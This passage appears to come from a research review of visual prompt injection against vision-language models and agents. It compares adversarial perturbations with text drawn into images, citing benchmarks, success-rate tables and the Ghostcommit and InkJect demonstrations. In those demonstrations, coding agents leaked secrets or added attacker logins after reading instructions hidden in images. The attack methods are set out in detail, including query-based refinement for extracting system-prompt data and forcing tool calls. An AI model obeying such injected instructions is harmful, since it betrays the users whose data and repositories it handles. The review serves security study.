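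The success rates for any one model are less certain than they look in the table. On Claude Sonnet 4.6, M-Attack succeeded 9% of the time for Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy and 42% for Yuan and colleagues, even though the second group required a higher similarity. Both groups used the same budget and images of 224 by 224 pixels. Chance probably doesn't explain the gap, since the 95% confidence interval around the 9% is about 5% to 16%. Differences in implementation or in the model's settings might. Zhao and colleagues' own results also changed when they went from 100 image pairs to 1,000, with success falling from 60% to 53% on GPT-6 Astra and from 76% to 61% on GPT-6 Luna.

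Despite these discrepancies, every 2026 study found at least one attack that often makes leading closed models misdescribe a picture when the perturbation is limited to 16/255. That is a lot of evidence against the idea that secret weights protect a model from this kind of error.

### When a wrong description is enough

The stranger with the scanned advertisement gains little from a wrong description. He can make a closed model report that the page shows a beach, but this leaves the repository intact. Other attackers need only the wrong description.

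Content moderation is the clearest case. A platform may ask a model whether an uploaded picture contains violence or sexual content, and an attacker wants the answer to be no. Nie and colleagues tested altered versions of a public set of unsafe images. Averaged over four categories, the share detected fell from 76.3% to 9.1% for GPT-5.5 and from 65.7% to 1.0% for Claude Opus 4.8. The models' answers included harmless descriptions, in one case of a decorated kitchen where the picture showed violence. The attacker's task is easy because any innocent description will do and he controls the entire image.

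Nie and colleagues' perturbations also reduced the average accuracy of six commercial models on a standard set of ordinary questions about photographs, from 60.7% to 16.1%. A user who asks an assistant what is in a picture could therefore get a confident wrong answer even if no instruction has been injected.

Product recognition is another plausible target. A seller who controls a listing's photograph might alter it so that a shopping agent mistakes one kind of item for another. This could influence what the agent buys even though the seller never gives it a command. To pass off a cheap watch as a particular expensive one, however, the seller would have to make the agent see the right brand and model. The experiments are much better evidence for large changes of category, such as making a model see a dog as craft tools.

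Zhao and colleagues altered chest X-rays so that GPT-4o described the target picture 97% of the time. The targets were the same pictures as in their other tests and had nothing to do with chests, so a doctor would notice the false report. A subtle false diagnosis would be more dangerous, but the experiment did not measure how often an attacker could produce one.

### Why "dog" is easier than a delete command

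Transfer attacks lose the kind of detail that an injected command needs. A reply can name the wrong breed and still count as describing a dog, but a delete command has to be exact. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy assigned three keywords to each target picture. At least one appeared in 73% to 91% of replies, depending on the model and the version of the attack, but all three appeared in only 10% to 22%. Zhao and colleagues also checked for complete sets of keywords and found them in 16% of replies from GPT-6.1 Sol, 20% from GPT-6 Astra and 48% from Claude Sonnet 5.5. If replies often miss one of three everyday words, they are unlikely to reproduce a repository name exactly.

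The attacker also has no photograph that means "delete this repository" to use as a target. He could target the sentence itself, since CLIP encodes text as well as images, but Ding and colleagues describe a mismatch between pictures and text much like the one that defeated Bagdasaryan and colleagues. Alternatively, he can use a picture of the written sentence as the target. The closed model must then recover the words from a blurred trace and obey them instead of reporting that they are there. Unlike in a white-box attack, the optimisation doesn't involve the language model, so nothing corrects a wrong letter.

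### Faint text plus a perturbation

Ding and colleagues tried to get around these problems with CoTTA, the combination of faint text and a perturbation described earlier. It keeps the whole change within 16/255 and adjusts the text's size and angle during the optimisation. The text alone has little effect unless the user asks whether the picture contains text, so the perturbation has to make the model attend to it.

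The perturbation pushes the altered picture towards two targets: the sentence as CLIP's text encoder represents it, and a picture of the sentence in white letters on black. At each step, the method also changes the second target, moving it closer to the text representation and away from the altered picture so that a gap remains for the perturbation to close. It also rotates between paraphrases of the sentence, which should help the attack transfer to other models but doesn't help convey the exact wording.

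Ding and colleagues tested two attack goals on 100 images each. In the first, the user asked for a caption, and the attacker wanted the model to give a short recommendation instead. In the second, the user asked a science question about a picture, and the attacker wanted the model to give the same wrong answer every time. Both tests used the 0.3 threshold described earlier.

| Model | Planted recommendation | Average similarity | Fixed wrong answer | Average similarity |
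|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 74% | 0.339 | 82% | 0.820 |
| GPT-5 | 53% | 0.249 | 58% | 0.576 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 81% | 0.348 | 79% | 0.787 |
| Claude 4.5 | 7% | 0.029 | 2% | 0.020 |

The average scores include failed attempts, so they limit how high the successes could have scored. On GPT-5, the successful recommendations averaged at most 0.249 / 0.53, or about 0.47, and that assumes every failure scored zero. Most of these successes must therefore have been loose approximations, although Ding and colleagues describe this as a test of exact output. For the wrong answers, the same calculation gives 0.576 / 0.58, or about 0.99, so nearly all the successes could have been exact.

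So a largely invisible change can apparently make some closed models give a precise short answer. This is the best evidence for command goals among the transfer results, though the answer was a stock phrase that suits almost any multiple-choice question. A model is less likely to write a tool call that contains an unusual name. Ding and colleagues count a command that the model carries out as a success, but they gave the models no tools in these tests. The direct comparison of the two attacks below includes a later retest of CoTTA.

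In a larger test on 1,000 images, the planted recommendation had success rates of 65% on GPT-4o, 54% on GPT-5 and 73% on Gemini 2.5, so the results do not depend on a lucky sample. Claude 4.5 resisted all the methods in the comparison. Its successors may not, since other attacks easily changed Claude Sonnet 5.5's descriptions.

The faint writing mattered here too. Without it, success at planting the recommendation on GPT-4o fell from 74% to 54%. Removing the picture of the sentence as a target lowered success to 22%, while removing the text target lowered it by only four points. But perturbations can carry some of the message without faint writing. When the researchers gave M-Attack and FOA-Attack, which use no overlay, a picture of the sentence as a target, M-Attack reached 29% on GPT-5 and 65% on Gemini 2.5, and FOA-Attack reached 22% and 69% on the same models.

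The distinction between drawing and computing may be less sharp than these figures suggest. Nie and colleagues amplified their perturbations and found outlines of the target objects in them. A perturbation whose target is a picture of a sentence may likewise contain very faint parts of the letters.

### Estimating the gradient from queries

An attacker who can query the closed model as often as he likes might try to do without surrogates. He adds a small random pattern to the picture, subtracts the same pattern from another copy, and compares how the model responds to each. Guan, Jin and Wang (2026), in *Crafting Adversarial Inputs for Large Vision-Language Models Using Black-Box Optimization*, use this estimate of the gradient:

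ĝᵢ = [ L(x + hΔ) − L(x − hΔ) ] / (2hΔᵢ).

Here Δ is the random pattern, h is a small number that scales it, and L measures how far the model is from producing the target text. Each estimate takes only two evaluations, whatever the size of the image, but it measures the slope along only one random direction. An image of 224 by 224 pixels has 150,528 values, so the cosine between a random direction and the true gradient is typically about 1/√150,528, or 0.0026. The attacker therefore needs a great many estimates to make progress.

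Guan and colleagues allowed 50,000 forward passes, which took 10 to 30 hours depending on the model. They attacked three older open models to jailbreak them, so their success rates are weak evidence of whether a stranger's image could inject instructions, but their query count is more useful for estimating cost. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy paid $0.0013 to $0.0018 per query to commercial models to build their attacks. At those prices, 50,000 queries would cost roughly $65 to $90 per image, which many attackers could afford.

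Limited feedback is a bigger obstacle than cost. Guan and colleagues calculate L from the probability that the model assigns to the target text. If a closed product returns only its written reply, the attacker has to use a cruder measure, such as how similar the reply is to the target. Two nearly identical pictures will often get replies that are equally unrelated to the target, so the difference in the formula is close to zero and the attacker can't tell how to improve the picture. The problem is worse when the target is an exact tool call, because almost every attempt fails in the same way.

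Query-based attacks have done poorly on commercial models. Abdelnaby and Elmahallawy tested a version of AttackVLM that starts from a transferred picture and refines it with about 800 queries. It took 20 minutes per image and succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-5, 2% on Gemini 3.5 Flash and never on Claude Sonnet 4.6, even with a description goal, which is the easier kind. Their own attack got much more out of 121 queries because it used them to find the sensitive parts of the picture and computed the gradients on surrogate models. Better ways of using feedback may exist, but at present queries look more useful as an aid to transfer than as a replacement for it.

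### Public parts inside closed products

A product can keep its main model secret and still rely on a public component. In *Dissecting Adversarial Robustness of Multimodal LM Agents* (ICLR 2025), Wu, Shah and colleagues attacked web agents by perturbing images that a captioning model would read. In such an agent, the captioner describes each image and the main model receives the description as text. If the captioner's weights are public, the attacker has white-box access to it even if the main model is secret.

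This removes the hardest part of a command goal. The attacker optimises the picture until the captioner writes the desired sentence, and the agent then copies that sentence verbatim into the main model's input. The white-box results described earlier, including those in which faint perturbations forced exact sentences, apply to the captioning step. The main model still has to treat the caption as an instruction, so after that step the attack works like any other text injection. A text filter could also check the caption before the main model receives it.

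This attack requires an agent with a separate captioner, and developers have less reason to add one now that leading models accept images directly. Without a captioner, the attacker must go back to transfer. Wu and colleagues also had a transfer method, which alters the picture to match the text representation of the target sentence. When Ding and colleagues used it to plant their recommendation, it succeeded 3% of the time on GPT-4o, 7% on GPT-5, 4% on Gemini 2.5 and never on Claude 4.5.

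## How well does text written into an image work?

Perturbations that transfer to closed models tend to lose the exact wording of a command. The stranger with the advertisement avoids this problem if he simply writes the command in the scan's margin, because the model can then copy the repository's name letter by letter. For the attack to succeed, the model has to read the writing, treat it as an instruction, and carry the instruction out correctly:

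P(success) = P(reads) × P(obeys, if it reads) × P(completes, if it obeys).

The first and last terms tend to rise as models get better at reading and at using tools. To stop the attack without making the model less useful, a developer has to lower the middle term.

The first term matters more when a command includes something like a repository name, because a model can't guess it from context the way it can guess a blurred everyday word. If the model reads each character correctly 95% of the time, and errors are independent, it gets a 15-character name right 46% of the time (0.95¹⁵). At 99% per character, the figure is 86%.

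### When few models could read well enough

Kimura, Tanaka and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Analysis of Large Vision-Language Models against Goal Hijacking*, tested five models from 2023. They used 500 pictures from a dataset that lists many possible tasks per picture, and drew two tasks at random for each. They asked for the first task in the typed prompt and, in a white margin above the picture, wrote an instruction to do the second instead. They counted the attack as a success only if the model did only the second task and got it right.

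| Model | Switched to the task in the image | Correct when it switched | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 17.0% | 92.9% | 15.8% |
| Gemini 1.0 Pro | 9.4% | 70.2% | 6.6% |
| InstructBLIP | 4.4% | 40.9% | 1.8% |
| BLIP-2 | 3.4% | 41.2% | 1.4% |
| LLaVA-1.5 | 0.8% | 75.0% | 0.6% |

Success rose with a model's accuracy at reading text of about the same length, with a correlation of 0.861. This is weak evidence because only five models were tested (the p-value is about 0.06), and GPT-4V and Gemini were also better at following instructions generally, which could explain some of the pattern. The test also doesn't isolate the effect of size. The LLaVA-1.5 model had 13 billion parameters and did worse than a BLIP-2 model with a language model about half as large. The tiger photograph described earlier is better evidence on size, because every model could read the writing in it but only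 the larger ones followed it.

Kimura and colleagues found that models switched tasks more often when the hijacking text was typed into the prompt than when it appeared in an image. This was true even of GPT-4V, which read the images accurately, so in 2023 it already gave somewhat less weight to instructions in images. The success rate also excludes replies that did both the original task and the injected one, an outcome many attackers would prefer. For example, an attacker might want the user to get a normal answer about an advertisement while the agent deletes a repository.

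### The same harmful request, typed and drawn

*Reading Between the Pixels*, a paper by Cisco researchers, found that the best readers among today's models are not the easiest to attack, which suggests that reading ability is no longer the main limit. The study gave four models 1,000 harmful requests from a public collection of jailbreaks, both as typed text and as images of black letters on white at twelve font sizes from 6 to 28 pixels. GPT-4o judged whether the model had complied.

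| Form of the request | GPT-4o | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Mistral Large 3 | Qwen3-VL 4B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image, 6 pixels | 0.3% | 1.2% | 15.0% | 23.9% |
| Image, 8 pixels | 3.5% | 10.5% | 67.9% | 40.8% |
| Image, best size for that model | 7.7% | 21.6% | 75.5% | 48.2% |
| Typed text | 35.6% | 46.6% | 85.0% | 48.9% |

The first two rows show the effect of legibility. Success rose steeply as the letters grew to about 10 pixels and then stayed roughly level, so making letters bigger doesn't help once a model can read them. Like tiny letters, heavy blur lowered success, from 18% to 0.7% on Claude and from 74.5% to 26.7% on Mistral.

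Above that size, models differ mostly in how readily they comply. Qwen3-VL 4B, a small open-weight model, complied about six times as often as GPT-4o. Putting the request in an image instead of typing it made little difference to Qwen's compliance, but GPT-4o and Claude complied much less often with the image version. Older work had found that images were a good way around safety training. The Cisco researchers cite FigStep, an attack that rendered harmful requests as images and succeeded 82.5% of the time on open models.

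Later safety training is a plausible reason why GPT-4o and Claude now resist, but this is unconfirmed because nobody compared the same model before and after that training. If training is the reason, developers have applied it unevenly. Mistral Large 3, a recent large model, complied with three quarters of the drawn requests.

Part of the gap between typed and drawn requests comes from the choice of prompts. About 23% of the prompts came from GCG, an automated search that tunes a string of typed tokens until a model complies. A picture of that string doesn't give the model the same tokens, so it should be less effective. On GPT-4o, success with these prompts fell from 76% typed to 5% drawn. Based on the study's figures for each type of prompt, the success rates without them would be about 23% typed and 8% drawn on GPT-4o, and 43% typed and 20% drawn on Claude. Excluding them therefore narrows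 the gap considerably on GPT-4o but hardly changes it on Claude.

The researchers also looked for a way to predict which images would work. They used public embedding models, which like CLIP encode both text and pictures, and measured the distance between a drawn request and its typed original:

d = ‖ v_image / ‖v_image‖ − v_text / ‖v_text‖ ‖.

Across font sizes, success rates were higher when the embedding distance was smaller, with correlations between −0.71 and −0.93. Legibility again seems to explain most of this. Between 10 and 28 pixels, the distance in one embedding model kept falling, from 1.19 to 1.09, but success also fell, from 6.4% to 5.7% on GPT-4o and from 21.6% to 18.0% on Claude.

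### Models that read the request and refuse it

Balakrishnan and Mendapara distinguished more directly between failing to read a request and refusing it. They picked 50 requests that worked on both GPT-4o and Claude when typed but failed on both when drawn as hard-to-read text, and sorted the failures by cause. With letters 6 pixels high, GPT-4o reported that it could not read the text in 35 of the 50 cases and refused in 10. The researchers then applied the perturbation mentioned earlier, which makes such text easier for a model to read. Reading failures dropped to 10, but refusals rose to 28, and only one request succeeded. Cisco, on its blog, takes this as a sign that GPT-4o's safety training holds once the model can read the request.

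Claude did less well in the same kind of test. When the text was heavily blurred, it gave an empty response in 39 of 50 cases. After the perturbation, it gave an empty response in only 14 cases and complied with the request in another 14. Poor legibility had been protecting Claude, and its refusals only partly replaced that protection.

A low success rate can mean that the model failed to read the instruction or that it read the instruction and refused. Fifty hand-picked requests can show that both happen, but not how common each is. A model that fails to read an instruction today may well read it after the next upgrade, and then only a refusal would stop the attack.

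Both Cisco studies tested jailbreaks, so there was no user's task for the text to override, and the model's only reason to refuse was that the request was harmful. A command to delete a repository, by contrast, is harmful because the wrong person gave it. The same words from the repository's owner would be a normal request. A model could therefore refuse every request in the Cisco tests and still obey the command in the scan.

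The researchers also turned off the separate filters normally used with the three commercial models. Those filters would presumably have caught more of the typed requests than the drawn ones, at least where they check only text. So in a finished product, typing could have a smaller advantage than in the table, or be less effective than drawing.

### Agents that find an instruction during another task

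In *VPI-Bench*, Cao, Lim and colleagues (2025) tested conditions much closer to those an outside attacker would face. They built working copies of shopping, travel, news, email and messaging sites and put a malicious instruction where an outsider could plausibly place one. This was a pop-up advertisement on the copies of Amazon, Booking.com and BBC News, and an email or chat message on the other two. The attacker knew neither the user's task nor the model. The user asked the agent for something ordinary, such as finding the cheapest pair of glasses, and then left it to work unsupervised.

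The benchmark has 306 cases. In just over half of them, the attacker wanted the agent both to leak private information and to take an unauthorised action, such as changing a file or sending a message. Cao and colleagues planted suitable files and accounts for the agents to find, so they could check whether the harm had happened. Three language models voted on the outcome of each run. Their vote matched human labels 98% of the time on whether the agent had attempted the malicious task and 95% of the time on whether it had completed it.

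Two of the agents were versions of Claude that controlled a whole computer, working from screenshots in Anthropic's framework. The other six controlled only a browser, through an open-source framework. The table shows the share of cases in which the agent completed the attacker's task, averaged over three runs.

| Agent | Amazon | Booking | BBC | Messenger | Email |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computer: Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 4.4% | 12.2% | 0.0% | 51.3% | 44.9% |
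| Computer: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 31.7% | 36.7% | 16.7% | 46.2% | 37.2% |
| Browser: Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 100.0% | 98.3% | 96.5% | 16.7% | 36.7% |
| Browser: GPT-4o | 87.7% | 84.2% | 49.1% | 60.0% | 40.0% |
| Browser: GPT-5 | 96.5% | 84.2% | 96.5% | 76.7% | 50.0% |
| Browser: Gemini 2.5 Pro | 96.5% | 84.2% | 84.2% | 73.3% | 46.7% |
| Browser: Llama 4 Maverick | 73.7% | 86.0% | 87.7% | 53.3% | 30.0% |
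| Browser: DeepSeek-V3 | 79.0% | 75.4% | 82.5% | 70.0% | 41.7% |

The high browser figures are poor evidence about images because the malicious text appeared both on the screen and in the page's HTML code, which the browser agents could read as ordinary text. DeepSeek-V3, a text-only model, attempted the attacker's task in every case on three of the five sites. These rows show that browser agents of 2025 obeyed instructions on web pages, but we don't know how much the picture of the page contributed.

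The first two rows are the relevant ones for text written into images, because the computer agents worked from screenshots. Claude Sonnet 3.7 completed between 17% and 46% of the attacks, depending on the site. That is well below its results in the browser framework on Amazon, Booking and BBC, but the two setups differed in several ways. Anthropic's framework added its own defences, the browser agent had the HTML, and the two kinds of agent were given different malicious tasks. The Messenger results also rest on few cases, since the benchmark has only 23 across both kinds of agent.

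Newer models did not reliably resist the attacks better. On Booking, Sonnet 3.5 recognised the pop-ups as attacks in 64% of cases, while Sonnet 3.7 did so in only 17%. GPT-5 completed at least as many attacks as GPT-4o on every site. On BBC News, this was partly because GPT-5 was more competent. GPT-4o attempted the attacker's task in 95% of cases but finished only 49%, while GPT-5 attempted all of them and finished 96.5%. Competence is the last term of the product at the start of the section, and greater competence helps the attacker.

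How often agents followed the injected instruction depended heavily on what the user had asked for. Gemini 2.5 Pro attempted the attacker's task in 97% of the email cases when the user wanted it to reply to messages, but in only 17% when the user wanted a summary. Replying already involves sending messages, so an instruction to send another looks less out of place. The malicious email's position in the inbox mattered less, and the attack worked on both Claude agents whether that email came first or last.

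That is mildly good news for the user with the scanned advertisement, whose question about the page has little to do with a delete command. The BBC results for the two computer agents fit this, since the user there wanted a news summary and attacks succeeded least often. But the browser agents had the same sort of task on BBC and mostly followed the injected instructions, so a user can't count on an unrelated task for protection.

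The benchmark is good evidence that text on a screen could hijack an agent in 2025, but weak evidence of how often such attacks would succeed now. All eight agents ran on models that are now more than a year old, and developers have had time to train against this kind of attack.

### Two demonstrations from July 2026

More recent evidence comes from Ghostcommit, an attack on coding agents that Sudipta Chattopadhyay and Murali Ediga of the ASSET Research Group, at the University of Missouri-Kansas City, disclosed on 11 July 2026. According to NSFOCUS's *AI Security Incident Case*, the attacker proposes a change to a shared software project. The change includes an image containing instructions and a text file of project conventions that refers to the image. Automated review tools skip images by default, and human reviewers rarely open them, so the change is accepted. Later, a developer asks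 a coding agent to do routine work. The agent reads the conventions, opens the image, and copies the project's passwords and keys into the code in a disguised form that the attacker can recover.

The ASSET researchers also examined 6,480 proposed changes to 300 of the most active public projects over 90 days to see how much review such changes get. According to NSFOCUS, 73% of the merged changes had received no substantive review from a person or a bot. On many projects, an attacker may therefore not need the image to get past a reviewer, though he would need it where a person or tool does read the text.

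Whether the agent followed the instructions depended heavily on the software around the model. A company blog post by Hyrax (2026) lists results from eleven combinations of coding tool and model. Cursor leaked the secrets with Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.5 and its own Composer-2. Google's Antigravity leaked them with Sonnet and two Gemini models. Anthropic's Claude Code refused with all three Claude models tested. In one case, Claude Opus running in Antigravity wrote the secrets into the code, then identified the trick and deleted them.

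According to Malwarebytes' *Ghostcommit attack hides malicious AI instructions in images* (2026), Sonnet in Claude Code read the same instructions it had read elsewhere, but refused to follow them because leaking secrets was inappropriate. It gave no sign of rejecting them because they came from an image, so an attacker who asked for something less obviously wrong might have got further.

Ghostcommit is a weaker test of images than it first appears, because the text file told the agent to consult the picture. Coding agents are supposed to follow a project's conventions, so the agent had more reason to obey this image than it would a scan from a stranger. The picture mainly served to hide the instructions from reviewers. The results also show only whether each combination leaked, not how often the attack would succeed over many varied attempts.

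DeepKeep, a company that sells security for AI systems, announced the second demonstration, InkJect. Davison (2026), in *Visual prompt injection vulnerability bypasses AI guardrails*, reports DeepKeep's claims that it hid instructions in images in a public code repository and that GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4 Mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.5 were all susceptible. In the company's main example, a developer asked for a simple information page and the model also added a login system with administrator credentials for the attacker. DeepKeep says it told OpenAI and Anthropic.

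All of this comes from the vendor, DeepKeep, which says success varied between models but gives no rates, so the models may have obeyed nearly always or only occasionally. The basic claim is easy to believe because Ghostcommit used a similar method and succeeded against one of the same models, Claude Sonnet 4.6. The login example is more worrying than a plain theft of secrets because adding a login page is a normal task for a coding agent, so the agent might not refuse based on the action alone.

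DeepKeep's chief technology officer says that models which refuse an attack as text will obey it in an image, but this claim needs more evidence. The first Cisco study found the opposite on average for GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4.5, with all four types of jailbreak prompt working less well as images than as typed text. Both could be true if DeepKeep found particular commands that work better as images, or if the typed versions ran into text filters, which Cisco switched off.

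### Do models now treat writing in pictures as data?

Models follow typed instructions more often than instructions written into an image, which is the best support for the view that they have learned to report writing in a picture rather than obey it. This gap appeared on GPT-4V in 2023 and again on GPT-4o and Claude in Cisco's tests, and the later refusals show that illegible text was not the whole explanation. If developers have trained this distinction into current models, the models should usually describe an instruction that a stranger has written in the margin of a page without following it.

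But the tendency seems to be a matter of degree. The same Claude Sonnet that refused in Claude Code leaked secrets in two other tools after reading the same image. Chen and colleagues (covered in the next section) had little success with plain written requests but found much more effective wording by searching for it. Trail of Bits' *Weaponizing image scaling against production AI systems* (2025) describes extracting user data from Google's Gemini command-line tool with text that appears only once the system shrinks the image. A model that reliably treated image text as data would not have followed any of these instructions.

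Telling the model to ignore such text has had mixed results. Kimura and colleagues added one sentence saying this to GPT-4V's system prompt, and the attack's success rate fell from 15.8% to 1.8%. When Cao and colleagues added a warning to the system prompts of four agents, the attack success rate fell on some sites and rose on others, with no clear benefit overall. The difference may lie in the models' tasks. GPT-4V only had to answer questions about photographs, so it could safely ignore any instructions in them. An agent that works from screenshots has to act on much of what it reads, including button labels, error messages and forms. When a user asks it to deal with the requests in an inbox, it has to follow instructions that appear in the screenshot.

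For such an agent, a rule that separates pictures from typed text would block legitimate requests on the screen and let through the same attack in a page's HTML. The agent has to judge whether the user would have wanted the action. Claude Code's refusals show that a model can sometimes do this when the action is as suspicious as copying out every password in a project. An instruction to delete a repository is harder to judge when the user regularly asks the agent to tidy up old ones.

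## Which attack does better when both are tested on the same models?

The success rates given so far come from different models, images and definitions of success, so they can't be used to judge which attack is stronger. Three studies tested rendered text and perturbations on the same models with the same goals, and text did better in all three. How much this proves depends on how good the perturbations were and on what the attacker wanted the model to do.

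### The same pixel budget

*Text Prompt Injection of Vision Language Models*, by Ruizhe Zhu, tested both attacks under the same limit on how much they could change an image. The target was LLaVA-Next-72B, an open-weight model, which had to choose the breed of a cat or dog from four options in each of 500 photographs. The attacks tried to make it choose a randomly selected wrong option. Without an attack, the model got 91% of the photographs right.

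Zhu's program drew the text by finding areas of even colour in each photograph and shifting every pixel inside the letters by the full budget. The perturbations were computed on a related 7-billion-parameter model, because computing gradients through the victim's 72 billion parameters would have taken too much hardware. This surrogate has the same vision encoder as the victim, which should have helped the attack to transfer. One method raised the surrogate's probability of naming the wrong breed. Another used only the encoder and pushed its output towards the average for pictures of that breed.

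Zhu ran each method in two variants because LLaVA-Next prepares images with code that gradients can't pass through. In the strict variant, Zhu altered the original photograph, using a rewritten version of the code, which may differ slightly from the real code. In the relaxed variant, Zhu altered the image after preparation, which an outsider who only supplies a file can't do. The table shows how often the model chose the attacker's breed.

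| Attack | 8/255 | 16/255 | 32/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faint text, best setting | 37.6% | 65.4% | 76.6% |
| Surrogate's answer, strict | 4.2% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Surrogate's answer, relaxed | 6.0% | 8.2% | 9.4% |
| Encoder's output, strict | 4.0% | 4.8% | 5.4% |
| Encoder's output, relaxed | 7.8% | 11.8% | 12.6% |

The strict perturbations had almost no effect. The model already got 9% of the photographs wrong, and if those errors were spread evenly over the three wrong options, about 3% of all answers would match the attacker's choice by chance.

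The perturbations did more damage than the table shows, but the attacker usually couldn't control which wrong answer the model gave. At 32/255, the relaxed attack on the surrogate's answer made the model choose a wrong breed 46.2% of the time, but the attacker's breed only 9.4% of the time. With faint text, the model was wrong 77.0% of the time and nearly always chose the attacker's breed.

Zhu tried 15 combinations of font size and repetition and reported the best, which slightly favors the text attack. But at 8/255, every combination except those with the smallest font reached at least 17.4%, more than twice the best perturbation's result.

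The choice of victim matters more, because it was the only open-weight model in the tiger test described earlier that followed a written instruction. Text would probably have done much worse on the others. The perturbations were also fairly basic, with a single surrogate and 50 optimisation steps in one method and 400 in the other. Since the victim's weights are public, an attacker with enough hardware could compute gradients on it directly, which the white-box results above suggest would work far better. The comparison therefore applies to an attacker who must rely on transfer, and it tests a weak form of transfer. Zhu suggests that image size may also explain the poor results, since most earlier successes used images of 224 by 224 pixels and these were 672 by 672.

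### Agents on shopping sites and forums

In *AgentTypo*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2025) compared the two attacks on web agents, using 77 tasks and the perturbation attack from Wu, Shah and colleagues (2024), discussed earlier. In these tasks, the agent uses a copy of a classifieds site, a shop or a forum, and the attacker is an ordinary user of the site, such as a seller who can change only his own product photograph. The attacker wants the agent to report something false, such as a wrong email address, or to take a wrong action, such as putting his product in the basket. Wu and colleagues allowed a perturbation of 16/256 on that photograph, which typically fills less than 5% of the page.

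Li and colleagues used a program to choose where and how to draw the text. It tries different positions, sizes, colours and levels of transparency, and looks for the combination with the lowest value of

L = −(1/n) Σᵢ₌₁…ₙ sim(P, Cᵢ) + λ · d(x, x′).

Here P is the attacker's instruction and Cᵢ is the caption that the i-th of n stand-in models writes for the altered picture. The first term falls as the captions get closer to the instruction. The second term uses d, an estimate of how different the original picture x and the altered picture x′ look to a person. λ sets its weight. A language model then rewrites the instruction up to 20 times in response to what the agent did.

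The table gives results for an attacker who can change only the image. An attempt counted only if it worked in three separate runs.

| Model running the agent | Drawn text | Perturbation |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4V | 44% | 22% |
| GPT-4o | 45% | 23% |
| GPT-4o mini | 43% | 17% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 37% | 12% |
| Claude 3 Opus | 31% | 14% |

The gap was widest where the attacker needed exact characters. Drawn text got the agent to give a wrong email address 65% of the time, and the perturbation never did. Drawn text got it to give a wrong colour 42% of the time, compared with 14% for the perturbation. This would make sense if a transferred perturbation can suggest that a shirt is pink but can't spell out an address.

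Only the text attack had feedback from the agent, but this probably explains little of the gap. In a separate test, Li and colleagues drew the instruction in the perturbation attack's wording, without rewriting it, and used only the stand-in models to guide the layout. The drawn text still succeeded 41% of the time on GPT-4o, compared with 26% for the perturbation, even though text added to the page helped the perturbation in that test.

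These agents also received a caption of every picture, written by the model that ran the agent. An instruction drawn in the photograph could therefore reach the model a second time, as ordinary text in the caption. Drawn text would not have this advantage in an agent without captions. All five models are now old, and Li and colleagues acknowledge that high success rates required fairly conspicuous text.

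### Exact tool calls and private data

Chen and colleagues, from UC Berkeley and Meta, tested both attacks on a harder task and on much newer models. The six models were Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro and three open-weight models. In each of 100 cases, the user asked an ordinary question about a scanned document, and the attacker controlled only the scan.

The attacker tried either to extract a specific fact from the system prompt or to make the model issue an exact tool call. In the extraction cases, the system prompt contained an invented user profile and an instruction not to reveal it. An attempt succeeded if the reply contained the target fact, such as a health condition. In the tool-call cases, the target call was different each time, and the tool's description included an instruction to use it only if the user's request explicitly required it.

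Three of the attacks relied on perturbations:

- The attack by Wu and colleagues, built on four CLIP encoders. Chen and colleagues removed the budget, so the pixels could change without limit.
- TransferEns, which Chen and colleagues built themselves to give perturbations a better chance. It optimises the image on three small open-weight vision-language models until they produce the attacker's exact output in reply to the user's question. It also has no budget, and it accepts larger images than CLIP does.
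- CoTTA, the combination of faint text and a perturbation by Ding and colleagues.

The first two never succeeded on any model with either goal. CoTTA's success rate never exceeded 1% for private data, and its best result for tool calls was 10%, on Gemini.

TransferEns failed even though two of its surrogates, Qwen3-VL-4B and InternVL3.5-4B, are smaller versions of two of the victims. Chen and colleagues suggest that small differences in how models split text into tokens, format a conversation or choose the next word are enough to prevent an exact output. But they give success rates only for the six victims, so we can't tell how well the perturbations worked on the surrogates. If the perturbations often failed there too, the problem was partly the optimisation and not only the transfer.

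For drawn text, Chen and colleagues began with plain descriptions of the attacker's goal, modelled on those in VPI-Bench, the agent benchmark by Cao and colleagues. Their own attack, Repeat-After-Me, instead writes out the output the attacker wants. This leaves the model less to interpret and lets it comply while still answering the user's question. The attack also draws on a library of lines that worked before and refines the line for each case. In each round of refinement, a language model proposes 32 versions, the victim model responds to each, and a judge model scores the responses. The best version becomes the starting point for the next round. The table shows the share of exact tool calls as the researchers added each part.

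| Version of the attack | GPT-5.5 | Claude Opus 4.7 | Gemini 3.1 Pro | InternVL3.5-38B | Qwen3-VL-32B | Qwen3.6-27B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain description | 9% | 0% | 18% | 1% | 0% | 24% |
| Output written out | 6% | 4% | 32% | 29% | 41% | 78% |
| With library | 6% | 6% | 75% | 51% | 82% | 85% |
| With refinement | 47% | 47% | 85% | 85% | 100% | 96% |

Private data was easier to get. The full attack succeeded 90% of the time on Claude, 99% on GPT-5.5 and Gemini, and between 82% and 100% on the open-weight models. Plain descriptions never extracted private data from the three commercial models. The attacker does not have to know the data in advance, and the model only has to mention it somewhere in its reply.

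### What happens without the queries

The strongest objection to this comparison is that the text attack could query the victim model up to 1,600 times per image, while the perturbations were made without querying it. Refinement accounted for most of the text attack's success on the two most resistant models. Without refinement or the library, drawn text succeeded 4% of the time on Claude and 6% on GPT-5.5. The perturbations scored 0% on both. With 100 cases per model, the difference on Claude could easily be chance (p ≈ 0.12), and the result on GPT-5.5 is only modest evidence of a difference. The gap is clearer on Gemini, where drawn text succeeded 32% of the time, compared with 10% for CoTTA and zero for the other perturbation attacks.

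Perturbations are made on surrogate models, so a fairer test is to refine the text on one model and use it on another. Chen and colleagues took the lines they had refined on Claude Opus 4.7 and tried them on the other two commercial models, where the lines succeeded 20% of the time on GPT-5.5 and 39% on Gemini. Those rates are 43% and 46% of what refining directly on each model achieved, but they are still far above the success rate of every perturbation.

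The text attack had a better surrogate because it could use a leading commercial model. This is an advantage of the method itself, since refining text requires only a model's replies, which anyone can buy. Even with 1,600 queries, the perturbations would probably not have matched the text attack. One perturbation attack described earlier used about 800 queries per image and reached only 3% on GPT-5, even with a description goal.

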